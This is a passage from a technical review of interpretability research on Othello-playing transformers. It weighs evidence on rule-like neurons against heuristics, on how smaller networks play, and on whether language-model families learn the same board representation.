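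The mechanism also isn't quite a shared rule, because different heads cover different regions of the board and the account fits edge squares and central squares to different degrees. Its main weakness is typical of a heuristic, since averaging over past positions can give the wrong colour when older evidence outweighs a recent flip.

### A rule about flips that failed its test

Neuron L1N1411 looked like an exact detector for one set of captures. Judging by its weights, it fires when a player places a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and captures the diagonal line of discs between it and their own disc on C2. The student suspected that the network had neurons like this for every possible capture, with each capture defined by its direction, the number of discs captured and the disc at the far end. If so, the network would compute flips using rules specific to particular squares.

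The test had three steps:

1. Over 10,000 games, the student compared each neuron's average activation when a given rule applied with its average when the rule didn't apply. If the difference was large enough, the student assigned the neuron to that rule.
2. For each tested move, the student worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons assigned to them, and replaced the activations of all others with their averages.
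3. A probe then read which discs the network marked as flipped, and the student compared this with the reading from the intact network.

The selected neurons did no better than a baseline that replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except in the later layers. So many neurons there had been assigned to rules that the test left many of them active.

The student took this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The evidence does seem mild, because the threshold for assigning neurons may have been too loose and the student had thoroughly checked the code on only one example. The test is also severe. If the network computes many overlapping guesses about flips and uses other neurons to correct the wrong ones, removing those other neurons would spoil the result even if the selected neurons do what the student thought. The failure is therefore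 evidence against a set of flip detectors that work on their own, but weaker evidence against flip detectors existing at all.

### From the board to legal moves

The evidence for exact conditions is much better in the second step. The 2024 group counted every capture ray that can make a move legal, treating each combination of starting square, direction and length as a separate pattern, and found 1,036 on the whole board. A corner has 18 because the ray can run in three directions and capture between one and six discs.

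The group then treated each neuron as a detector that answers "yes" whenever its activation is above some threshold, and checked the answers against 60,000 board positions. The score was F1, which combines precision P (how often a "yes" is right) with recall R (how many of the true cases get a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons above this threshold in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all the patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

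The real coverage may be slightly higher. Of the 1,036 patterns, 76 cannot occur in a game because they start on one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. If the percentages are out of all 1,036, 75.2% corresponds to about 81% of the 960 patterns that can occur. But coverage could also be overstated, because a neuron's F1 is measured over its whole group of patterns. A ray of five or six discs is rare, so a neuron could miss it and still score above 0.99.

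When the group switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move they detect fell by 1.5% on average, while other squares changed by only 0.03%. In layer 7, the last layer, switching off a neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. The group suggested that layer 7 evens out the probabilities of the legal moves, as training on random games requires. Otherwise, a move that is legal along three rays might score higher than a move that is legal along only one.

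This could also compute the "or" that Li and colleagues could not detect with their single-square edits. Several neurons can each raise a move's score for a different ray, and the last layer can then level the scores. Nobody has traced the whole process for a particular move, though.

### A dispute that is partly about words

By the definitions above, a neuron that reliably detects a complete capture ray follows a square-specific rule, because the move is legal whenever that pattern is on the board. The 2024 group nevertheless counted these neurons as part of its bag of heuristics. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), including two members of the 2024 group, call similar neurons "rule-based".

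A precise firing condition can also be mistaken for a correct rule. Singh and colleagues cite L1N421 as a neuron that follows an explicit logical rule, and Cao and colleagues describe it as part of the capture-rule circuit, which fires after a capturing move and flips the opponent's discs. L1N421 does have a clear firing condition, but it also fires when the column has not been captured, and then what it writes to the board is wrong.

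Researchers can agree about what a neuron does and still disagree about whether to call it a rule or a heuristic. Their substantive disagreement is about how much of the network consists of neurons with simple conditions of either kind.

### Fitting decision trees to neurons

Singh and colleagues addressed this by using decision trees to predict a neuron's activation. A decision tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question. Here the questions concern 320 facts: whether each square is mine, yours or empty, which square was played last, and which discs the last move flipped. The facts come from the true board, though trees that used the network's own representation of the board performed about as well.

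They fitted a decision tree to each neuron on 6,000 games, with at most four questions along any path. Each path that ends in a high activation can be read as a condition, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine". If there are several such paths, the neuron responds when any one of their conditions holds.

In layer 5, the trees predicted more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. A weighted sum of the same facts predicted activations less well, which is evidence that the neurons respond to combinations of facts rather than to each one separately.

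A tree limited to four questions can check a ray that captures one disc, which takes three facts (the empty square, the opponent's disc and the mover's own disc), or two discs, which takes four. A longer ray takes at least five, so deeper trees might explain more neurons. But even a neuron that meets the R² threshold of 0.7 can have up to 30% of its variation unexplained. The trees fit best in layers 5 and 6, where the network is mainly computing which moves are legal, and less well in the earlier layers that compute the board state.

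A neuron's effect may be unclear even when the condition that activates it is known. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best indicate that the last move flipped G2. Two of them mark G2 as "yours", as expected, but the other two write something else related to G2. A good decision tree explains when a neuron fires, but a researcher still has to look at the neuron's output weights to find out what it does.

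To test whether the trees captured how the neurons contribute to the network's predictions, the researchers replaced whole layers of well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they switched the same neurons off or fixed them at their average values, its performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. They left out layer 7 because simple rules didn't explain its neurons well.

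### Taking away one reason why a move is legal

Singh and colleagues ran a more specific test on each of the 60 playable squares. For each square, they picked two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column, and randomly chose one as the target and the other as the control. They used the trees to find all neurons that respond to the target pattern and set those neurons' activations to zero. They did this in positions that contained the target but not the control, and in positions that contained the control but not the target. If the neurons detect the target, the model's prediction of the move should worsen much more in the first set of positions.

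These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block:

| Effect on the move | Target pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |

Without the 12 playable squares around the centre, the effect is ten times as frequent with the target pattern on the strictest measure (0.077 against 0.0076). With all 60 squares, it is about four times as frequent (0.058 against 0.015), because those 12 gave weaker results. Their neurons may share more functions.

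The contrast is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe, but other parts of the network clearly contribute too. In about two thirds of the cases on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability after the researchers switched off every neuron they found for the pattern. It also nearly always remained more probable than the illegal moves, with an accuracy of 99.8%. Some of these moves may also have been legal along a third line, since the published set-up only rules out the control pattern. But Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves that their method misses.

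In the bachelor's thesis, the student gave the last MLP only two inputs, the output of layer 0 and the output of the last layer's attention heads. This cuts off all direct contributions from layers 1 to 6, including those from the pattern neurons. In 1,024 games, the top-1 error rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. Most of what the last MLP needs therefore seems to reach it through attention heads in the same layer. Those heads may well be passing on the output of the pattern neurons, but none of the experiments on individual neurons traced this route.

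The network also uses some real heuristics in this step. The 2024 group found neurons, such as L0N18, that fire according to how far the game has progressed, almost regardless of the moves. This is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and more often legal later. The group also noticed that illegal empty squares next to a disc tend to get higher scores than other illegal squares. A legal move must be next to a disc, though that alone doesn't make it legal. The network may start with rough conditions like these and then use the exact detectors to decide between the remaining squares.

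### A shared format is not a shared rule

If the network handles squares one at a time, it might also represent them separately. The usual linear probe models them this way, using 192 separate directions with no link between the one for "yours on e4" and the one for "yours on e5".

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a probe with fewer separate parts. It learns one vector r for each square s, one vector f for each possible content c (mine, yours or empty), and a way of turning the network's activations into a matrix B. The score for "square s contains c" is then

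$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

The new probe uses the same three content vectors for all 64 squares. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, it has 58% as many parameters as the ordinary probe, but it read the standard model's board with 99% accuracy. When the researchers used a standard method to compress the ordinary probe to about the same size, its accuracy was 85%. Edits based on the new probe also changed the network's predictions almost without error.

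The square vectors partly reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a given square's vector belong to squares that touch it on the board. Some of this comes from the game and the probe, because a probe trained on random codes for the same boards partly showed the same geometry. But the distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random codes.

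A shared rule would need a common format like this, since one computation can work on all squares only if their contents are represented in the same form. But the format doesn't show that such a rule exists, because thousands of separate heuristics could all produce results in it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself treats squares and contents as separate components, and they leave how the format relates to the network's mechanisms for later work.

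The heuristics appear to write to a single copy of the board. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a probe had found after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to chance. This is consistent with other neurons correcting one neuron's mistake, since they all add to the same copy.

### Nearly all of it comes from one network

All the counts and tests of neurons above concern the standard model. They support the claim that it has exact detectors for most capture patterns and that these detectors, alongside other mechanisms, influence its predictions of legal moves. The evidence on how the model computes the board state is good for empty squares. For ownership, it consists of one traced circuit, an approximate account of the attention heads and a failed test of flip rules. This makes heuristics the better guess, but doesn't establish that the model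 relies mainly on them. A network with the same architecture, trained from different random weights, could rely on exact detectors and heuristics to different degrees.

Some evidence comes from a second network. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained their own Othello-GPT with six layers, an internal vector of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters, compared with about 25 million in the standard model. They used dictionary learning, which splits a network's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Like the neurons in the standard model, these features are tied to particular squares. One is active when the latest move was on a certain square and flipped the disc above it, and another when a certain square is a legal move.

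They also traced two computations that resemble those in the standard model. In the first, attention heads copied the colours of several discs from earlier moves, with one head for the player's own moves and another for the opponent's. The second detected flipped discs. The attention heads in the first layer collected three consecutive moves on the same line and the colours of the discs, and the MLP in the next layer combined them like a logical "and", so two white discs with a black one between them meant that the black disc had turned white.

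He and colleagues chose these cases for their clean structure and do not claim to understand the network in general. They found colour copying and square-specific features in a much smaller model too, but did not establish how much of the model's play depends on them. Researchers have also studied features in networks trained on a 6×6 board, but no one has repeated the full set of neuron counts and controlled tests on another 8×8 network.

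The standard model's size is a particular reason for caution. It has 16,384 MLP neurons, or about 17 for every capture pattern that can occur in a game. That is enough for a network to have a separate detector for nearly every pattern and to make several overlapping guesses about the same disc. A network with far fewer neurons might have to use each one for several patterns or learn a method that needs fewer detectors.

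## Do the findings hold in smaller and larger transformers?

Transformers much smaller than the standard model still make legal moves, and researchers can still read the board from them. Whether a network uses that internal board seems to depend on its depth. Editing this internal board had no effect in a one-layer transformer, but worked about as well with four layers as with eight. Little is known about how smaller networks compute the board. Evidence on larger transformers comes mostly from general language-model families, which differ from the standard model in more than size.

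### From one layer to eight

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks on more than 20 million synthetic games, varying the number of layers from one to eight and using either one or eight attention heads per layer, but otherwise keeping the same design. They then checked 29,500 predictions in 500 other games. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, which means it made about three illegal predictions per game. The other four networks in the comparison scored between 98.6% and 99.9%, and the best of them made an illegal prediction about once every 17 games.

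With player-relative labels, a linear probe predicted the board state from the eight-layer network's activations with 90.8% accuracy after the first layer, 94.8% after the second, 97.1% after the third and 98.3% after the fourth. Accuracy levelled off at 99.5% from the sixth layer. Accuracy at a given layer was about the same regardless of how many layers followed, so a probe on a one-layer network gets about 91% of the board right and about six of the 64 squares wrong.

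That is better than a baseline that records only who played where, which scored about 81% for Garg with the same labels. If the baseline would score similarly on the games that Hazineh and colleagues used, a single layer closes about half of the remaining gap. It must therefore have computed something about captures, even though one layer can't follow a long chain of them.

To find out whether the networks use the board, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves. In the worked game, after f5, f6, e6, White can play either f4 or d6. The test would then go as follows:

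1. Give the network the game with f4 and record its scores for Black's next move.
2. Give it the game with d6 instead, and after one chosen layer replace the activations with ones that represent the board after f4. A learned linear map, roughly the reverse of the probe, turns the board into activations.
3. Compare the new scores with those from step 1, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

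If the later layers use the board, the edited network should score moves as if White had played f4. The researchers averaged the similarity over 50 games and compared it with the similarity without an edit.

In the eight-layer network, edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were near their most accurate there. The one-layer network didn't respond to edits. A network with four layers and only one head per layer gave similar results to the eight-layer network, so networks start responding to edits somewhere between one layer and four. The four-layer result also shows that a network can use its board representation without separate heads in the same layer for the mover's and the opponent's past moves.

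These results are less precise than counts of wrong moves. Two positions that differ by one move share many legal replies, so their scores are similar even without an edit, and the "similar results" were judged by comparing plots. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics late in the game, when few continuations remain. But Nanda and colleagues successfully edited the standard model's board in late positions by changing several layers instead of one, so the weak late results may come partly from the editing method.

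### Why a board can be readable but unused

The edit fails in the one-layer network because it comes after the network's only layer, leaving only the linear classifier that turns activations into move scores. A linear classifier can't apply the capture rule. In the worked position, changing e5 from black to white should make c3 illegal for Black, but only because d4 is white. The classifier would change the score of c3 by the same amount whatever was on d4. Even if the network represented the board perfectly at that point, editing that representation could not change the predictions in the right way.

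This result therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses a representation of the board earlier in its computation. Within the single layer, the attention heads could collect a rough board and the MLP could use it to find legal moves. Testing this would require editing the activations between the attention heads and the MLP. The existing edits show that the board a probe reads from the layer's output doesn't affect the network's prediction of the next move.

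Training can produce such by-products in several ways, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain. They split the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, into three parts for any chosen layer and move:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

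The direct part comes from predicting the next move with the activations at that point. The pre-cached part comes from predicting later moves, where attention heads can use those activations. The shared part comes from every path that doesn't pass through those activations. This part still affects the activations because a transformer uses the same weights at every move, so a computation that is useful at move 30 also runs at move 10.

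They trained an Othello-GPT with six layers and a width (the length of the internal vector) of 256. They fitted linear probes to it, then repeated the training run exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the activations towards the final board representation. They did this separately for discs whose colour affects the next legal moves and for discs whose colour doesn't. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number means that this part of the gradient moved the activations towards the final representation.

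| Part of the gradient | Disc affects the next legal moves | Disc doesn't affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network learns about the discs that matter now from the direct signal, and it keeps some information about the rest because of the other two parts. The probes are also more accurate on the discs that matter now than on the others, and the gap grows with depth. The measurements cover only the 16 central squares, every fourth move and a single training run.

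Pre-caching can't explain the readable board in a one-layer network, since no later attention head reads the output of its only layer. That leaves the direct and shared parts as possible explanations. Some of the board may also be readable only because it correlates with the move scores. If the activations give c3 a high score, a probe can predict that c3 is empty and that a neighbouring square probably holds an opposing disc.

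### Two networks on a smaller board

Experiments on a 6×6 board need less compute because it has 32 playable squares instead of 60. One programmer, new to the field, trained an Othello-GPT on this board as a side project and described it on a blog. The model has eight layers, eight heads, a width of 256 and about 6 million parameters, and was trained on 2 million random games without passes. Its most probable move was legal 99.97% of the time. It made no errors in the first 11 moves or on the last one, and its highest error rate was 1.4%, at move 27.

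Linear probes with player-relative labels classified more than 98% of the squares correctly around the sixth layer. The programmer also found a neuron like the standard model's pattern neurons. It detects an empty square on the right-hand edge with an opposing disc next to it and one of the mover's discs behind that, then raises the empty square's score. The programmer did not edit the network's internal board, so the project supports the claims about legal play and readability but doesn't test whether the network uses that board.

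One attention head in this network unexpectedly specialises in a single square, D5. It mainly checks whether anyone has played there and marks the square as empty or occupied, and D5 alone accounts for over half of the variation in its output. In the standard model, the traced heads that copy recent moves treat all squares alike. Being smaller evidently didn't force this network to use the same computation for every square. The network had apparently already identified the empty squares two layers earlier, and the analysis found no explanation for why a later head checks D5 again.

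*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a UCLA master's thesis, describes an even smaller network trained on about 5.7 million random games of 6×6 Othello. (This Zhang is not Hazineh's co-author.) The network has six layers, eight heads and a width of 128. Its top-k legality is 99.62%, which isn't directly comparable with the blog's 99.97% because the blog's figure counts only the most probable move.

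With player-relative labels, a linear probe read the board state from this network's activations with 79.0% accuracy after the first layer, 98.0% after the fifth and 96.8% after the last. The best linear probe with black-and-white labels reached 75.5%. Player-relative labels therefore also have an advantage on a smaller board, in a network that is a quarter as wide and uses a newer form of attention. The low accuracy after the first layer might reflect the narrower network, but baseline accuracy could also differ on the smaller board.

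### Splitting a small network into features

Zhang examined the network with two tools that rewrite its activations in terms of many separate features. A sparse autoencoder takes the 128 activations after a layer, turns them into 8,192 possible features, sets most of these to zero, and reconstructs the activations from the rest. A transcoder similarly takes an MLP's input and uses a few active features to reproduce the MLP's output. A feature is active only when its input exceeds that feature's threshold.

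Zhang trained these tools to preserve the network's move predictions while using few features. When one of them replaced the original activations or MLP at any single layer, top-k legality stayed above 99.2%. On average, transcoders used 10 to 30 features at a time in the first five layers and 228 in the last.

Decision trees with up to ten questions were then used to predict when each feature was active, based on about 700 facts about the game. The share of transcoder features that a tree predicted almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. For sparse autoencoders, it fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Many of the early features record simple facts, such as whether anyone has played on a given square. A few in later layers are just as simple. One is active when a particular square holds an opposing disc. Another detects the endgame and is active when there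 are at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves.

Zhang sees the decline as consistent with a bag of heuristics, with simple local conditions early and combinations that are hard to describe later. But F1 measures how easy it is to describe when a feature is active, not whether the feature follows a rule. A feature for "this move is legal" could be right in every position and still need a very deep tree to describe it, since a move can capture in eight directions. A feature with a simple condition could also write something false to the board, as neuron L1N421 sometimes does in the standard model. Zhang also found that 13 to 20% of features probably depend on facts missing from the list.

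These results don't show that smaller networks rely less on rules, because the two sets of decision trees were tested differently. In the standard model, the trees predicted how strongly a neuron fired and fit best in the later layers, which looks like the opposite of Zhang's trend. Zhang's trees predicted only whether a feature was on or off, with a much stricter threshold.

Zhang also edited individual features during a game. In one position, two features recorded which square the last player had used. Swapping their values so that they indicated a different square cut the total probability of moves that only the real move made legal from 12.7% to 0.2%. It raised the probability of the one move that only the substituted move would have made legal from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another position, Zhang switched off nine features in the fifth layer that were tied to an opposing disc on one square.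 The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, but stayed at 0.02% when Zhang switched off an unrelated feature instead. The total probability of moves that should have become illegal fell only slightly, from 25.7% to 21.8%.

In a third position, switching off a feature improved the prediction, raising the total probability assigned to legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. This would be expected if the feature were a heuristic that was wrong in that position. All these edits come from a single game, so they show that particular features can affect predictions but not how much of the network works this way.

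None of the features Zhang describes is a capture rule that works everywhere on the board. This is only weak evidence against a shared rule, because the method would probably not find one even if it existed. Each transcoder feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to another, as a neuron does. If an MLP applied the same rule to many squares, the transcoder would most likely represent it as many square-specific features.

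### Would a smaller network have to share its computations?

The 2024 group that proposed the bag of heuristics suspected that the standard model's size encouraged this solution, since a network of the same size can learn chess, whose game tree is nearly $10^{100}$ times larger than Othello's. They conjectured that a smaller network might have to use each neuron for several conditions, or even learn a more general algorithm.

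In a related report, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang thought that learning the board and the rules is probably the most efficient way to play legally without memorising games. This would support the conjecture if "the rules" meant a single computation that the network reuses in every part of the board.

A commenter on the 2024 report questioned whether reusing a general rule would save space. The network has to check all the squares in a single pass, so its MLPs would need a copy of the rule for each place on the board. Storing the exact condition for each place might take no more space than those copies.

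The commenter also pointed out that a general flip calculator would need the finished board from the previous move, which a transformer can't compute in time. The network has to work from partly computed boards, and guesses that are usually right are a natural way to do that.

No published experiment appears to address this objection for captures. The objection is less convincing for attention heads, since the standard model's move-copying heads work for any square. But copying doesn't involve checking whether several squares meet a condition together, which is the hard part of the capture rule.

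The small networks trained so far may not be small enough to test the conjecture. Only 316 capture patterns can occur on a 6×6 board, compared with 960 on an 8×8 board. The table assumes the usual design, in which each MLP is four times as wide as the network's internal vector.

| Network | Board | Layers | Width | MLP neurons | Neurons per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 8×8 | 8 | 512 | 16,384 | 17 |
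| Hazineh and colleagues, four layers | 8×8 | 4 | 512 | 8,192 | 8.5 |
| Hazineh and colleagues, one layer | 8×8 | 1 | 512 | 2,048 | 2.1 |
| Rofin and colleagues | 8×8 | 6 | 256 | 6,144 | 6.4 |
| 6×6 network from the blog | 6×6 | 8 | 256 | 8,192 | 26 |
| Zhang | 6×6 | 6 | 128 | 3,072 | 9.7 |

The blog's network has a quarter of the standard model's parameters but more neurons per pattern, because the game shrank more than the network did. Even the one-layer network has two neurons per pattern, and one neuron can cover several patterns that make the same move legal. Its weaker play is therefore probably due more to too few steps of computation than to too few neurons. A good test of the conjecture would keep the depth fixed and reduce the width.

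Zhang's results hint that a narrow network uses its neurons for several purposes. Each MLP has 512 neurons, but keeping top-k legality at about 99.5% took 743 transcoder features in the third layer and 800 in the last. Some of these may be duplicates, since one feature in the third layer had 29 near-copies. If the count is roughly right, the network fits more conditions into fewer neurons, which is the milder half of the conjecture. The count doesn't show that the network has learned a general algorithm.

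### Different sizes and different random seeds

Two networks of the same size can also differ because their training began from different random weights, which a number called the seed determines. Linear probes seem to read the board about equally well despite this difference. Nanda and colleagues probed the standard model, and Hazineh and colleagues probed their own eight-layer network. The accuracies of their probes differ by at most 0.1 percentage points at the earliest point in the network, three layers later, and at their best.

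No similar comparison exists for how networks compute the board. No published study appears to have counted rule-like neurons in Othello networks of several sizes or over several seeds. *MetaOthello* adds several newly trained networks, but all have the standard model's depth, width and number of heads. Rofin and colleagues used ten seeds for their toy tasks but only one for Othello, and Cao and colleagues were still using a standard-size network in 2026.

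Such a study would train networks of several widths, with several seeds at each width, until they reached the same top-k legality. It would then measure:

- the share of possible capture patterns that have an accurate detector, and how much switching off those detectors affects the moves they support
- how often neurons that write to the board are wrong when they fire
- whether a condition found in one place also appears at its mirror image, since reflecting the board across a long diagonal leaves the game unchanged

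A difference between widths would be meaningful only if it were larger than the variation between seeds. If narrow networks still played legal moves with fewer dedicated detectors, they would have to be combining several conditions in each neuron or sharing a computation. If sharing saves no neurons and each neuron can't handle more conditions, a smaller share of the networks' moves should be legal as the number of detectors falls.

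Sparse dictionaries could help distinguish combined conditions from a shared computation, but the features they find can also vary with the random seed used to train them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains several sparse autoencoders on the same language model and finds that some features reappear in nearly every run while others almost never do. Features from an untrained GPT-2 can also score highly for interpretability. To attribute a difference in features to the Othello networks themselves, a study would therefore need several dictionaries for each network and an untrained network for comparison.

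## Do different language-model families learn the same board?

Yuan and Søgaard trained language models from seven families on nearly 24 million synthetic Othello games, and the models learned to play moves that were almost always legal. This is good evidence that legal play doesn't depend on the details of the network that Li and colleagues built. All seven are transformers, though, so the result doesn't extend to other architectures. Yuan and Søgaard also conclude that the families learn the same board, because their activations look alike once rotated into alignment. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the comparison has no baseline and the networks in it often predict illegal moves. Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit any activations or trace how a network computes captures, so they didn't test whether these models use a board or how they would compute one.

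### The seven models

GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only models like the standard model, in which a single stack of layers processes the moves so far and predicts the next one. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the input and a separate decoder uses the result to generate the output. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a little over 100 million parameters, while the versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 have about 7 billion each. Yuan and Søgaard trained every model twice, once from weights pretrained on text and once without pretraining. The vocabulary again had one token for each of the 60 playable squares.

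The encoder-decoder and decoder-only designs differ less here than they would in translation. BART's encoder received only the first move of each game, and its decoder generated the rest. T5 had a similar set-up. Black has four possible first moves, so the encoder's output can only indicate which of the four was played. The decoder must infer everything else from the later moves, much as GPT-2 does. The study therefore doesn't show what an encoder would learn from a whole game.

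### Legal play on the full data set

All 14 networks had a top-1 error below 0.1% after training on the full synthetic set. The table shows how they did after training on fewer games, and how often they failed when generating two moves in a row. Each cell gives the percentage without pretraining, then the percentage with it.

| Model | Design | 20,000 games | 2 million games | Full set, two moves |
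|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 26.8 / 32.4 | 10.4 / 14.1 | 5.2 / 6.2 |
| BART | encoder-decoder | 31.7 / 35.8 | 16.3 / 16.6 | 4.2 / 5.1 |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 28.7 / 36.9 | 10.1 / 13.9 | 3.4 / 4.6 |
| Flan-T5 | encoder-decoder | 23.7 / 25.4 | 7.7 / 8.7 | 2.8 / 3.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | decoder-only | 35.4 / 41.5 | 10.2 / 7.6 | 5.5 / 5.2 |
| Mistral | decoder-only | 34.4 / 30.6 | 8.3 / 7.7 | 3.0 / 3.8 |
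| Qwen2.5 | decoder-only | 37.8 / 39.3 | 9.2 / 10.8 | 3.3 / 3.9 |

Neither design has a consistent advantage. The one-move results on the full set can't show how the families rank, because an error rate "below 0.1%" could be 0.01%, the same as the standard model's, or nine times that.

The two-move error rates, about 3 to 6%, are hard to reconcile with the one-move error rates. According to Yuan and Søgaard's formula, the network receives its own first move as input before it predicts the second. If the first move is legal, the second prediction is another one-move prediction from a legal position, so the pair should fail in roughly 0.2% of cases at most. The reported rates are at least 14 times as high. Yuan and Søgaard attribute the gap to the difficulty of planning ahead, but choosing a legal reply in a random game requires no planning. The network's top-ranked moves might lead to positions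 where it predicts poorly, or the test might have differed from the formula. Until someone explains the gap, these figures are poor evidence about planning.

### Pretraining and size

Pretraining on text usually made the networks worse at Othello. Yuan and Søgaard report errors for each model with and without pretraining on four smaller synthetic training sets, of 2,000 to 2 million games. The pretrained version had the higher error in 24 of the 28 comparisons, and Mistral accounts for three of the four exceptions. GPT-2, BART and Flan-T5 also improved faster at the start without pretraining when trained on 2,000 to 32,000 games.

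Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language interferes with a model's learning of the rules of the game. Their use of default training settings throughout might also matter, since settings that suit random starting weights may not suit pretrained ones. The pretrained models' disadvantage mostly disappears with enough data. With the full dataset, there is no visible disadvantage in one-move errors and a gap of about one percentage point in two-move errors.

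The evidence on model size is mixed. Yuan and Søgaard trained small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, T5 and Flan-T5 on 20,000 games, and the larger versions made fewer errors, especially on synthetic games. They conclude that size is critical. But with the same number of games and no pretraining, the three 7-billion-parameter models had the highest errors in the table, higher than even the smallest GPT-2. With 2 million games, these models did slightly better than GPT-2, and on the full set all the one-move errors were below 0.1%.

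Differences of a few percentage points between families probably mean little. The study gives one figure per setting, with no spread over random seeds, and some of the figures are odd. For example, the pretrained Flan-T5's error rose from 25.4% with 20,000 games to 45.0% with 200,000, then fell to 8.7% with 2 million. More games shouldn't make a network that much worse, so the training runs must have varied a lot.

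It is also unclear what "without pretraining" means for two of the large models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Yuan and Søgaard trained only LoRA adapters for these models, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. This is a common way to adapt a pretrained model with little compute. Without pretraining, however, nearly all of the model's 7 billion parameters would stay at their random initial values. Yuan and Søgaard don't say in their description of the models whether they did this or trained these versions in full. The difference matters for their comparison of activations, which uses the versions without pretraining.

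### How to compare the activations of two networks

Two networks can store the same information and still produce activations that look unrelated. Training doesn't determine which of a network's internal coordinates will hold a given fact, so coordinate 17 in GPT-2 has no particular connection to coordinate 17 in BART. To compare the networks, a researcher first has to map one set of coordinates to the other, a step called representation alignment.

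Yuan and Søgaard borrowed their method from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, who used it to match English word vectors with those of other languages. The supervised version works like this:

1. Give both networks the same partial game, and save each network's activations at the latest move after the last decoder layer. The two vectors form a pair. Yuan and Søgaard took their pairs from 1,000 games.
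2. Put the vectors from one network into the columns of a matrix X and their partners into the columns of Y. Find the matrix W that brings WX as close as possible to Y.
3. Look for vectors that are now each other's nearest neighbours, treat them as a new list of pairs, and fit W again. Repeat this a few times.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and their partners, and average it.

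Step 2 is known as the Procrustes problem. W may rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them, and under this condition the best W can be computed directly:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into two rotations and a set of stretching factors. Because a rotation preserves distances and angles, a close fit means that the activations form nearly the same shape in both networks, so two positions that are close together in one are close together in the other.

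The unsupervised version starts without any pairs. A small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish mapped vectors from the second network's own vectors, while W learns to make them harder to distinguish. Once the two sets of vectors roughly overlap, nearest neighbours can serve as pairs and the method continues from step 3.

The formula needs vectors of equal length, but GPT-2's smallest version uses 768 numbers per vector and Mistral uses 4,096. Yuan and Søgaard describe the method without explaining how they handled this difference.

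### Scores from 69 to 97%

Yuan and Søgaard aligned seven pairs of models on both championship and synthetic games, using supervised and unsupervised versions of the method. The 28 similarities range from 69.2% (BART and T5, supervised, championship games) to 97.2% (BART and Mistral, unsupervised, synthetic games). These percentages are cosines multiplied by 100, not the share of squares on which two networks agree. A cosine of 0.692 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between a mapped vector and its partner, and 0.972 to about 14 degrees.

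The abstract gives a higher figure, "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding" for all models. Yuan and Søgaard use "grounding" to mean that a network trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. None of the 28 alignment scores reaches 99%, and all of them compare networks with each other rather than with a board. It would have been useful to measure accuracy by mapping a position from one network to the other and checking whether the nearest vector belongs to the same position. Conneau and colleagues did the equivalent for languages, using dictionaries to count how often their map led from an English word to its correct Italian translation (66.2% of the time in one test).

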